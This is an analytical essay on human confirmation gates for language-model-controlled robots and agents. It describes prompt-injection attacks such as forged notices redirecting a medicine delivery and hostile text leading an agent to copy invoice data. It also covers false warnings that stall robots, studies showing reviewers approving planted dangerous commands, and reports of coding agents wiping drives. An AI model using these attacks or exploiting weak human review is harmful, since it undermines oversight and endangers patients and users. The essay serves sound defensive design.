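That makes 509 requests, of which 1.9% are for hijacked actions. At one action every 30 seconds, the robot would take about 83 hours to propose 10,000 actions. The operator would answer about six requests an hour and see a hijacked action about once every nine hours, which may affect how closely they look at each request.

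If h is the share of actions that are hijacked, r is the trigger's recall on those actions and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of requests that concern a hijack is

hr / (hr + (1 − h)f)

Improving recall would hardly change the share of requests that concern a hijack, which would be only 2.0% even with perfect recall. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half of all requests to concern a hijack, the trigger would have to wrongly flag no more than about one action in a thousand. The software-agent checkers that Ning and colleagues tested have much higher false-alarm rates. Even DeAction, at its lowest false-alarm rate of 7%, would send the operator about 707 requests, of which about 8 would concern a hijack.

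The share of requests worth making may be much higher than the 1.9% that can stop a hijack. Some of the others may concern an irreversible action or a protected zone, for which the hospital wants confirmation even without an attack.

The figure of 10 hijacked actions in 10,000 is a guess. Laboratory tests can't replace it because the researchers put the hostile notes in the scene themselves, so the tests don't measure how often robots encounter such notes in normal use. GPT-4o obeyed the notes 27% of the time in Samarakoon and colleagues' test. At that rate, 10 hijacked plans would take about 37 encounters with a hostile note. A hospital's robots might have no encounters for a year, then many in a short time if somebody tapes a note beside a lift they all use.

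### Where to place checks in a long task

Operators can also check work at intervals, instead of only when an action looks suspicious. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how far apart those checks should be for software agents that do tasks such as shopping or editing images. They did not study robots.

In an initial study, eight people used three existing agents. Users of these agents mostly see the result only when the whole task is finished, and seven of the eight participants disliked this. When the result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

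The model puts a time on each part of this process. Checking more often takes more of the user's time, but it leaves fewer steps to search and repeat after a mistake. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + V(m − 1)]

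The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. The diagnosis time covers steps i + 1 to m, and the redo time covers steps m to j. The probabilities come from the agent's accuracy at each step, assuming that one mistake invalidates every later step. The software starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

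One of the researchers' simulations used a 16-step image-editing task in which a check took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds and repeating a step took 10 seconds. Suppose the agent makes its first mistake at step 2. If the only check comes at the end, the user spends 6 seconds finding the mistake and the agent spends 150 seconds repeating 15 steps. With a check after every fourth step, the agent repeats only three steps, so finding and fixing the mistake takes 36 seconds instead of 156, though the three extra checks add 30 seconds. If the first mistake is at step 16, the extra checks save 36 seconds of searching, only 6 seconds more than they take.

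The best schedule of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In the 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right. When accuracy varied within the task, the checks clustered around the least reliable steps. They were further apart when checking was slower, or when searching or repetition was faster.

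Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps, using both methods for each kind of task. The model's schedule reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.70 seconds with one check at the end to 228.86 seconds. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred checking at the end and 2 had no preference.

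The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, since participants only had to consider the most recent steps.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every trial in the timed comparison contained a mistake, but at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none. Extra checks on those runs only take up time. No one in the study worked with a check after every step. Instead, the researchers simulated schedules with randomly placed checks at a range of frequencies, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best of them in all three tasks.

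A robot's operator couldn't use the same schedule for every action. The model places checks after the steps they examine and measures a mistake only by the time needed to find, correct and repeat it. That is reasonable if a robot has put boxes on the wrong shelf, but it can't take back a dose of medicine that a patient has already swallowed. If the planner got 99% of steps right, the schedule would place its only check after the patient had taken the medicine. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later work should account for more than time and consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A robot could use scheduled checks for reversible work and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

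The model also assumes that people find the errors. In the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. In a robot, a missed error would let the task continue from a state that the software wrongly treated as verified.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

The rates quoted above for robots planned by language models come from written tests, simulations and short trials, not from deployment in the field. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are a different kind of robot, but they are a useful comparison because they work among the public and regularly call on remote staff.

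In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their vehicles requested help from remote operators, for example per mile or per trip, and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose the frequency.

The companies' replies describe the kinds of help they provide. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the truck company's staff can only give information or advice, and that the frequency varies. The other companies' letters describe help ranging from approving a plan to driving the vehicle.

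| Type of help | What the remote person does | Companies that describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approves a plan the vehicle has proposed, or suggests another | May Mobility, Motional |
| Advice | Answers a question or suggests a path, which the vehicle may reject | Aurora, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox |
| Takeover | Drives the vehicle slowly when everything else has failed | Tesla, which also gives advice |

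May Mobility's staff approve or suggest choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which is quite close to a confirmation gate for off-task actions. Motional's vehicle stops safely, then sends a description of the situation, a proposed plan and a request for help. A takeover is different because the vehicle has no plan it can carry out alone, so including takeovers in a confirmation rate would mix failures with requests for permission.

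May Mobility argues in its letter that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. This is partly true, because the types of help differ so much, but a company could publish its definition along with its number. The one figure in Motional's letter is the share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. This doesn't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

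Waymo says in its letter that its cars may request more context even when they can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person replies. The cars may therefore send far more requests than people answer. If a car is free to continue without an answer, neither number is strictly a confirmation rate, because a confirmation gate would hold the action until a person answered.

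Staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on the rate. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, for more than 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 paid trips a week. That is about 11,760 staff hours a week, or one hour for every 34 trips. Assuming each answer took 30 seconds, the staff could have answered up to 1.4 million requests a week, or about 3.5 per trip. The actual rate may have been anywhere from that to almost zero.

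### When every vehicle asks at once

An average rate of confirmation requests can be misleading, as a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a "confirmation check" first (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requested confirmation in a short time that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

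The requests had a common cause, so they were not independent. Early in the power cut, the cars passed most dark junctions without much trouble. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at dark junctions became a problem as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The surge in requests also delayed answers on the telephone line for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

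Waymo's account did not include the number of requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and said that people had to move more than 60 cars by hand. Dividing 1,600 by 7,000 would not give a confirmation rate, because a car can stop without sending a request, or send one without stopping for two minutes. In January 2026, Waymo repeated its explanation to California's regulator. The headline of Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) indicates that the company did not provide the number of stalled cars.

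Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. With more cars on the road, the same caution at each junction produces more requests at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

A hospital could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one operator supervises 20 robots and takes 30 seconds to answer each request. If each robot asks once in every 25 minutes of work, the operator is busy about 40% of the time. Then a lift breaks down, and every robot needs an answer after every five minutes of work. The operator needs ten minutes to answer all 20, so each robot spends about half its time waiting.

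## Pausing the robot, presenting the request and resuming

Once the gate triggers a confirmation request, the robot needs a safe way to wait and the operator needs enough information to answer. The software then has to interpret the reply correctly and run only the action the operator approved.

### Where the robot waits

Stopping immediately is not always safe. A robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil can burn anyone who bumps into it. A delivery robot that stops in a doorway may block a hospital bed, and one that stops halfway across a road may cause a collision. During the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars added to the congestion while they waited for confirmation.

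The robot needs a hold state, a position it can keep without creating a new hazard or getting in the way for as long as a person is likely to take to answer.

| Situation | Hold state | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying a hot pan | Pan on a heatproof surface, hob off | Leave the pan there and end the task |
| Delivery robot in a doorway | Against the wall in a wide part of the corridor | Continue the task as signed, or return to base |
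| Robot crossing a road | On the nearest pavement | Stay there and alert staff |
| Arm holding an open bottle of solvent | Bottle upright with its cap on | Leave the bottle there and end the task |

The gate has to let the robot reach its hold state without another confirmation. Otherwise, the arm would have to hold the pan while waiting for permission to put it down. A hospital could list the waiting places and the movements needed to reach them in the signed mission. The safety gate would still check those movements for people and obstacles.

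The hold state should also let the robot act on either approval or refusal. For example, a robot that needs permission to change floors should wait outside the lift, because somebody upstairs may call the lift while the robot is inside.

### Asking before the point of commitment

The point of commitment is the last moment at which the robot can still follow either answer. When a robot pours from a jug, that moment comes just before it tilts the jug. For the medicine delivery, the serious point of commitment is the handover. There is an earlier one at the junction where the routes to Stations 101 and 103 separate, but a wrong turn there only causes a delay.

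Asking early can avoid a stop. Suppose the junction is 60 metres ahead, and the robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop. If the gate sends the request as soon as the planner changes the destination, the operator has 59 seconds to answer before the robot has to brake. If the gate waits until the robot reaches the junction, the robot stands still until the operator answers.

Requesting confirmation early only works if the planner looks far enough ahead. A planner that chooses one action at a time may give no warning before it proposes a handover. The scene may also change between the request and the action, so the software has to check it again after the reply.

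### When nobody answers

A timeout limits how long the robot waits, and a default determines what it does afterwards. Silence should never count as approval. This rule corresponds to level five, not level six, on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But blocking the proposed action doesn't determine what the robot should do instead.

A sensible default is an action the operator has already authorised. In the hospital case, the robot could continue to Station 101. If the station really has closed, the robot will arrive at an empty desk with the medicine still in its compartment and can ask again from there. Waiting indefinitely in the corridor would be worse, because the operator wanted the medicine delivered by 14:30.

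The deadline also limits the timeout:

latest time to answer = deadline − remaining travel time − safety margin

If the drive to Station 101 takes another 8 minutes and the hospital wants a margin of 4 minutes, the robot has to leave by 14:18. The battery or the hold state may impose an earlier limit. But if the timeout is very short, the robot will reject legitimate changes whenever the operator is busy.

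### Keeping several fallback plans open

A fast robot can lose some of its options before an answer arrives. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for a delivery drone that waits for a slow language model rather than a person.

A fast detector compares what the drone observes with records of normal flights, about 20 times a second. If something looks unusual, the detector starts the slow model, which decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of several safe regions, such as an alternative landing site. In the meantime, the flight controller keeps a feasible route to each of these regions and requires all the routes to begin with the same K steps. If uᵢ(k) is the control input at step k on the route to region i, then

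uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1 and every pair of regions i and j

The routes are identical at first, so the drone can start flying before one is chosen. If the slow model answers within K steps, every region is still reachable. In practice, the drone usually slows down to keep the regions reachable.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if a feasible plan exists at the start and the slow model always answers in time, the drone always has at least one way to safety and reaches the region that model chooses within a fixed number of steps. The proof also relies on an accurate model of how the drone moves.

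In the simulation, the controller allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer and planned 4 seconds ahead. The drone reached the chosen region in all 500 scenarios. A controller that planned fallback routes but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning a fallback only after it detected danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right region.

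Keeping every possible answer feasible works equally well with a human operator, but the time limit does not. Even GPT-4, queried from the drone's onboard computer, took almost 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step, and a person may take several minutes. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone travels less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds but 300 metres in two minutes. The routes cannot share a two-minute beginning unless the drone hovers for most of it.

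Sinha and colleagues included such an option in their tests with a physical drone, which could hover in a designated holding zone if other drones occupied both landing sites. A robot that has to consult a person could use their method for the first few seconds to reach a hold state without ruling out any of its choices, then wait there. The researchers do not specify what the drone should do if the answer comes too late. Human operators will often answer late, so the robot also needs a timeout and a default action.

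### How a summary can mislead the operator

The simplest request repeats the planner's explanation. After reading the notice, the planner might write:

> Station 101 has closed, so I will deliver the package to Station 103. Continue?

This is a poor request, even though the planner hasn't invented anything. It presents the notice's claim as fact and omits that the claim came from a sheet of paper, so the operator has no particular reason to phone Station 101. The request also leaves out that the package contains medicine and that the robot can't get the medicine back once somebody has used it.

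A written summary can also be wrong when nobody has tried to deceive the planner. In *Robot Confirmation Generation and Action Planning Using Long-context Q-Former*, Hori, Masuyama and colleagues (2025) trained models to generate, from cooking videos, steps for a single-arm robot and a sentence that a person could use to check the plan before the robot acted. Their baseline generated the sentence and the steps separately.

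In two videos, the baseline's sentence described a different action from its steps, so a person who approved the sentence would have approved something other than the robot's plan. In one video, somebody was chopping cabbage. The sentence described grating parmesan cheese over a salad, but the steps had the robot cut a potato. In the other, the correct action was to take fish out of hot oil. The sentence described removing patties from the oil, but the steps had the robot put a spring roll into it.

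Both outputs matched the video better when the researchers added information from neighbouring clips, subtitles and a second model's description, and the improved version got the cabbage and the fish right. These were small models, tested on videos without a robot, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But even with a better model, the sentence and the actions may disagree, so it is safer to generate the request from the action record that the gate will send to the motors.

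### A better request for Station 103

A useful request shows the original task, the exact action, its expected effect, the reason for asking and the evidence. For the notice in the corridor, it could look like this:

| Part | What the operator sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Your task | Take medicine package P1 from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. | Signed mission |
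| Proposed action | Change the destination from Station 101 to Station 103 and hand over P1 there. Package and deadline stay the same. | Comparison of the action record with the mission |
| Expected effect | P1 reaches Station 103 about 6 minutes after you approve. The robot cannot recover the medicine once someone has used it. | Navigation software and reversibility check |
| Reason for asking | Your task does not include Station 103. The new destination comes from text that the camera read. | Gate's reason code and provenance label |
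| Evidence | Photo of a notice beside the lift, taken at 14:09. Nobody has confirmed that it is genuine. | Camera record |
| Waiting | The robot is against the corridor wall. If you do not answer by 14:18, it will continue to Station 101. | Hold state and timeout |

The operator could then choose "Keep Station 101", "Change to Station 103" or "Return to the pharmacy", or press a button beside these options to phone Station 101. Each label states the outcome, so an operator who skims the request is less likely to misunderstand the choice than if the button said "yes".

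None of these entries relies on the planner's explanation. That explanation may still be useful, for example if it mentions a hazard, but the request should show it separately and label it as the planner's. The photo also needs a label because a convincing notice can mislead the operator as it misled the planner.

Predicting the effect is the hardest part to automate. Navigation software can estimate an arrival time, but predicting the consequences of mixing two liquids may require another model's judgement. If the system can't predict an effect, it should say so in the request, since an empty field might suggest that nothing will happen.

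### Approval of a whole plan in HAMMR

*HAMMR* (Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo, 2026) describes a language-controlled robot arm that needs a person's approval before any physical action. A planner sorts the instruction into a task category and fills in a prepared sequence of movements. To pick up a cube, the arm opens its gripper, approaches the cube, grasps it, keeps the gripper closed and moves to the target. Each step comes with a justification. For example, the arm moves to 15 centimetres above the object so that it can descend without a collision.

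The user can change parameters in conversation, for example by asking for a larger grasp offset. The system validates the new value and updates the plan. The planner has no access to the robot's tools at this stage, so it can't move the arm before the user approves. After approval, three other agents capture the scene, locate the objects and move the arm without asking again. The motion agent stops if a step fails.

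HAMMR also rates each plan as low risk if the task involves no grasping, medium risk if it involves one object, and high risk if it requires keeping track of several objects. These classes describe how complicated the manipulation is, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Pressing a button would count as low risk even if the button started a machine, while stacking toy blocks would count as high risk.

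The camera captures the scene only after the user has approved the plan, so the user approves picking up "the red cube" before the system has located one. If the software then selects the wrong object, the arm still moves, even though the user never approved that object. A second confirmation, with the selected object outlined in the camera image, would help when the choice of object matters.

In simulation, with GPT-5-mini as the planner, HAMMR succeeded in 67 of 75 trials, or 89%. It completed all 30 trials of reaching a target and pressing a button, 13 of 15 trials of stacking blocks, and 12 of 15 trials each of lifting an object and putting rubbish in a bin. Shanmugasundaram and Mäkitalo attribute the failures to perception and movement, not planning. The trials show that the system could carry out most approved plans, but they didn't test whether people would notice and reject a bad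 one.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

Even a precise description of the next action can omit what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in software agents. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hostile text leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

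Suppose a kitchen robot is allowed to mix leftovers and carry bowls to the dining room, but the operator has told it that nothing containing nuts may leave the kitchen. The robot adds a sauce with nuts to a bowl of vegetables and later asks for permission to take the bowl to the dining room. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot added to the bowl earlier.

The researchers' solution keeps a history of each item. When an agent makes something new from items z₁ to zₖ, the new item z′ inherits all their histories:

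history(z′) ⊇ history(z₁) ∪ … ∪ history(zₖ)

The symbol ∪ combines the histories, and ⊇ means the new history contains at least everything in them. This is deliberately cautious, because a file based on the invoice rows stays linked to them even if the agent copied only the totals.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact pending action as recorded by a trusted monitor, and a one-sentence statement of the combined effect, with links to the events that support it. The statement does not say whether the action breaks the restriction, so the reviewer still has to decide. The monitor never uses the agent's own account of what it did.

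Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | Catch rate | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
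| Ledger | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, but the ledger organised them around the consequence, so comparing the two measures the benefit of that organisation. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided somewhat faster with it.

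The ledger also did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events, and a small diagram might work better.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without people. It detected 89.2% of 120 prohibited actions. As an automatic gate for an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced attacked runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. In this test, the gate blocked any action whose history was incomplete. The researchers suggest that a real system could send those cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

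When the monitor missed some events, its recall on violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. Incomplete histories would be a bigger problem for a robot than for a software agent. Software can record every file an agent opens, but a cook may add nuts to a bowl while the robot's camera is pointing elsewhere.

### Reading the reply

The operator may answer with a button, a typed sentence or speech. Nwankwo and colleagues (2025), in *ReLI*, describe a system that accepts robot instructions in many languages and asks for approval before it carries out a plan with several steps. It turns a spoken reply into text, then converts the text into a list of numbers ψ that represents its meaning. A classifier with weights v applies the rule

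execute if v · ψ(reply) > 0, otherwise discard the plan

where v · ψ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Since the rule doesn't depend on particular words, it can treat "that is correct" as approval and "that is not what I meant" as rejection, in any language the underlying models handle well.

The rule has only two outcomes, so it has to classify an unclear reply as approval or rejection. An operator might answer with a question, such as "Where did you see that?", or with a condition, such as "Yes, but wait for the nurse", which would be lost if the reply were treated as approval. A score barely above zero has the same effect as a very high one, whether the robot is about to drive across a room or pour away a medicine.

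A third outcome, asking again, would make it possible to take the cost of each mistake into account. Suppose p is the probability that the reply means "yes". Borrowing the penalties from CATWAY, let executing after a "no" cost 20, discarding after a "yes" cost 4, and asking again cost 1. The expected costs are then

Execute: 20(1 − p)

Discard: 4p

Ask again: 1

The robot should execute the plan if the classifier's probability that the person said yes is above 95%, discard it if the probability is below 25%, and ask again in between. Misreading "no" as "yes" can lead to an irreversible action, while the opposite mistake usually leads only to another question, so the robot should need more certainty to execute than to discard. A designer would have to check that the classifier's probabilities are accurate before relying on these limits.

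Speech adds other sources of error, since the robot may mishear "one-oh-one" as "one-oh-three" or the microphone may pick up a visitor's "yes" instead of the operator's. As with text in the scene, the provenance label should prevent a voice from the corridor from approving anything. An authenticated button labelled with the outcome is probably safer than speech for an irreversible action, but speech may be good enough for minor questions, especially if the operator's hands are busy.

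### Rechecking the scene before resuming

An approval applies to the situation the operator saw, which may have changed by the time the robot moves. A patient may have walked into the robot's path, or someone may have swapped two cups on the table. The robot therefore has to observe the scene again and compare it with the summary stored with the request.

The comparison should cover only the facts that mattered to the decision. If it includes everything, a small change in lighting or battery charge will cause another request, and the robot may never act. For entry to a medicine store, the relevant facts might be that the pharmacist is present, the room is otherwise empty and the robot is still carrying the right package. If one of these has changed, the robot should return to its hold state and ask again.

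An expiry time on an approval limits the risk that the comparison misses something. The right length depends on how quickly the surroundings change. If people enter a room at random, once every ten minutes on average, there is a 5% chance that someone will enter within 30 seconds of an approval and an 18% chance within two minutes. A 30-second approval might suit this room, while approval of a new delivery destination could stay valid until the delivery deadline.

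The approval should also work only once. AuthGuard-R can record one-time steps in its register of finished missions, but Chepuri and Srivastava point out that this protection fails if a crash restores an older copy of the register. Unless the register survives a restart, a robot could pour a patient's medicine, crash, and pour a second dose under the same approval.

### Running only the approved action

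After the recheck, the gate should send the stored action to motion control rather than ask the planner to produce it again. A planner that receives the message "approved" may choose a different destination or object. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the reviewer saw and call for another check if those details change. They cite research reporting that some approval systems failed at this last step and carried out a different action from the one the person approved.

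A robot can't repeat a planned movement exactly, so the approval has to specify what may vary. For a delivery, the package, destination and recipient should stay fixed, but the robot may steer around a trolley if it stays in the permitted corridor. For pouring, the approval might fix the liquid and the container and set a maximum amount. Anything outside these limits would need a new request.

A record of each decision helps staff find out later what went wrong. AuthGuard-R logs each decision with a digest, a short code computed from the new entry and the previous digest. If somebody alters an old entry, all the later digests stop matching. As Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge, an attacker could still replace the whole log, so the system has to regularly sign the latest digest or store it elsewhere. A hospital would also have to save the request itself, because otherwise staff couldn't check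 whether the operator saw a misleading summary.

### False warnings that keep the robot waiting

If a sign can pause the robot but not redirect it, as suggested earlier, anyone who can put up a sign can stop the robot. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied spoken warnings that sound like ordinary safety alerts. Such an attack can work without the model breaking any rule, because the model stops for the same reason it would in a real emergency.

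They tested four models as planners for a simulated home robot, with seven versions of the planner's standing instructions, most of them designed to resist false warnings. Every version that reduced the number of stops also made the models respond less to real hazards. Under some versions, instead of stopping completely, the robot kept acknowledging the warning or alerting people without continuing its task. One model, Qwen3-VL, gave such unproductive responses in 9.8% to 59.8% of trials without a false warning, depending on the version.

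The way the robot received its orders made a clearer difference. False warnings stopped the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials, depending on the model, when the operator's instructions came through a separate text channel, and in 4.9% to 14.0% when the instructions came through the audio channel too. The models were also much less likely to stop for a false warning about something they could check with the camera. These tests covered the models' decisions, not a physical robot's movements.

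A gate can likewise check warnings against independent sensors. If a voice announces that a motor is overheating, the robot can read the motor's temperature. It could pause briefly in a hold state during the check, then continue if the reading is normal and the sensor is reliable. An emergency-stop button should work without this check, because a person may press it after noticing something the sensors have missed.

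A person will still have to answer some warnings, such as a notice that a distant station has closed. If a robot works for four minutes between false warnings and then waits two minutes for each answer, it loses a third of its time, and the operator has to answer ten requests an hour. Chepuri and Srivastava include this kind of stalling among the attacks they describe, but their proofs don't cover attempts to overload the gate.

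The gate can pause the robot less often by storing the operator's answer to a particular notice for the rest of the mission. It could also alert security staff when one place causes repeated pauses, since they can remove a notice that the robot can only ignore. However, a hospital should be careful about ignoring every later warning from a place with a history of false ones, because the floor may really be wet the day after someone puts up a false wet-floor notice.

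## How carefully people review repeated requests

A robot that stops for every doubtful notice may send its operator ten requests an hour, nearly all of them harmless. The confirmation step then depends on the operator to spot the harmful one. Programmers, doctors, pilots and people who search luggage for weapons do similar work, and researchers have measured how often they miss the few cases that matter. These measurements are only indirect evidence about robot operators.

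### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of how well people answer these requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

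Only 143 of the 1,053 testers rejected the command, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each command instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
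| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the 800 and the 6, and the other two counts follow by subtraction. The testers were a poor backup for the classifier, catching about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

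The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but it can't explain most of the failures, because about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

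Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following one person through a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who worked fastest and read least.

### A company testing its own product

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a low figure for people and a high one for the classifier. Having an outside vendor record the decisions guards against one kind of bias, but not against bias in the choice of commands, which may have resembled those the classifier was built to block. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the comparison doesn't measure how much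 harmless work auto mode would stop.

The testers worked in a disposable environment, so they had less reason to read a request than someone whose own files are at risk. Some may have approved everything to finish sooner. But they knew somebody was watching, which probably made a few of them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also studied real work, where the stakes were higher, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

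This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence about the cause, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The sample contained only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It also can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because it doesn't include the number of harmful requests that users rejected.

How well people review requests also depends on the task. A tester needs some technical knowledge to see why a command is dangerous, while a nurse can easily understand "deliver the medicine to Station 103". But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a request caused by a forged closure notice looks reasonable. A robot operator might therefore do better or worse than the testers.

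For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well a hospital's staff would review a robot's requests, and the study can't establish whether software reviews better than people in general. These limits do much less to weaken the finding that people approved a clearly dangerous request 910 times out of 1,053, even though it appeared on the screen and they had the power to stop it. Adding a confirmation step to a robot doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the action.

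### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. The company takes this as a sign that many of them rubber-stamp requests, approving by reflex without examining them. The rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

Suppose a share b of all requests is harmful, the reviewer catches a share c of those, and the reviewer also rejects a share w of the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

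(1 − b)(1 − w) + b(1 − c)

In the earlier example with rare attacks, about 2% of requests concerned a hijacked action. A perfect reviewer, who catches every harmful request and rejects nothing else, would approve 98%. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate of 13.6% would approve 99.7%, and one who never read anything would approve 100%. These reviewers provide very different levels of protection, but their approval rates span only two percentage points. A small difference in w, for example because one reviewer also rejects commands that are merely clumsy, could easily hide that gap.

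Anthropic's other comparison is between single requests and whole plans. Users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which the company reads as closer scrutiny. This may be right, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users objected to each step of a plan with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, they would reject a 16-step plan

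1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

of the time without reading any step more carefully. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which has nothing to do with harm. To find out whether plans really get more attention, a researcher would have to place the same harmful step in a plan for some people and in a single request for others.

A hospital that recorded only its operators' approval rate would not learn whether they were right to approve the requests. The planted command in the controlled study avoids this problem because the researchers knew which request was harmful.

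### When people switch the requests off

Some users avoid repeated requests by turning them off in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed certain commands to run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

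For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about coding agents and files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, an agent had caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm.

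Problems with the user's review contributed to the failure in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had been running with automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. A few involved both. The user's review was often only part of the failure, since the model's mistakes contributed in 168 of the 290 reports and inadequate safeguards in 218.

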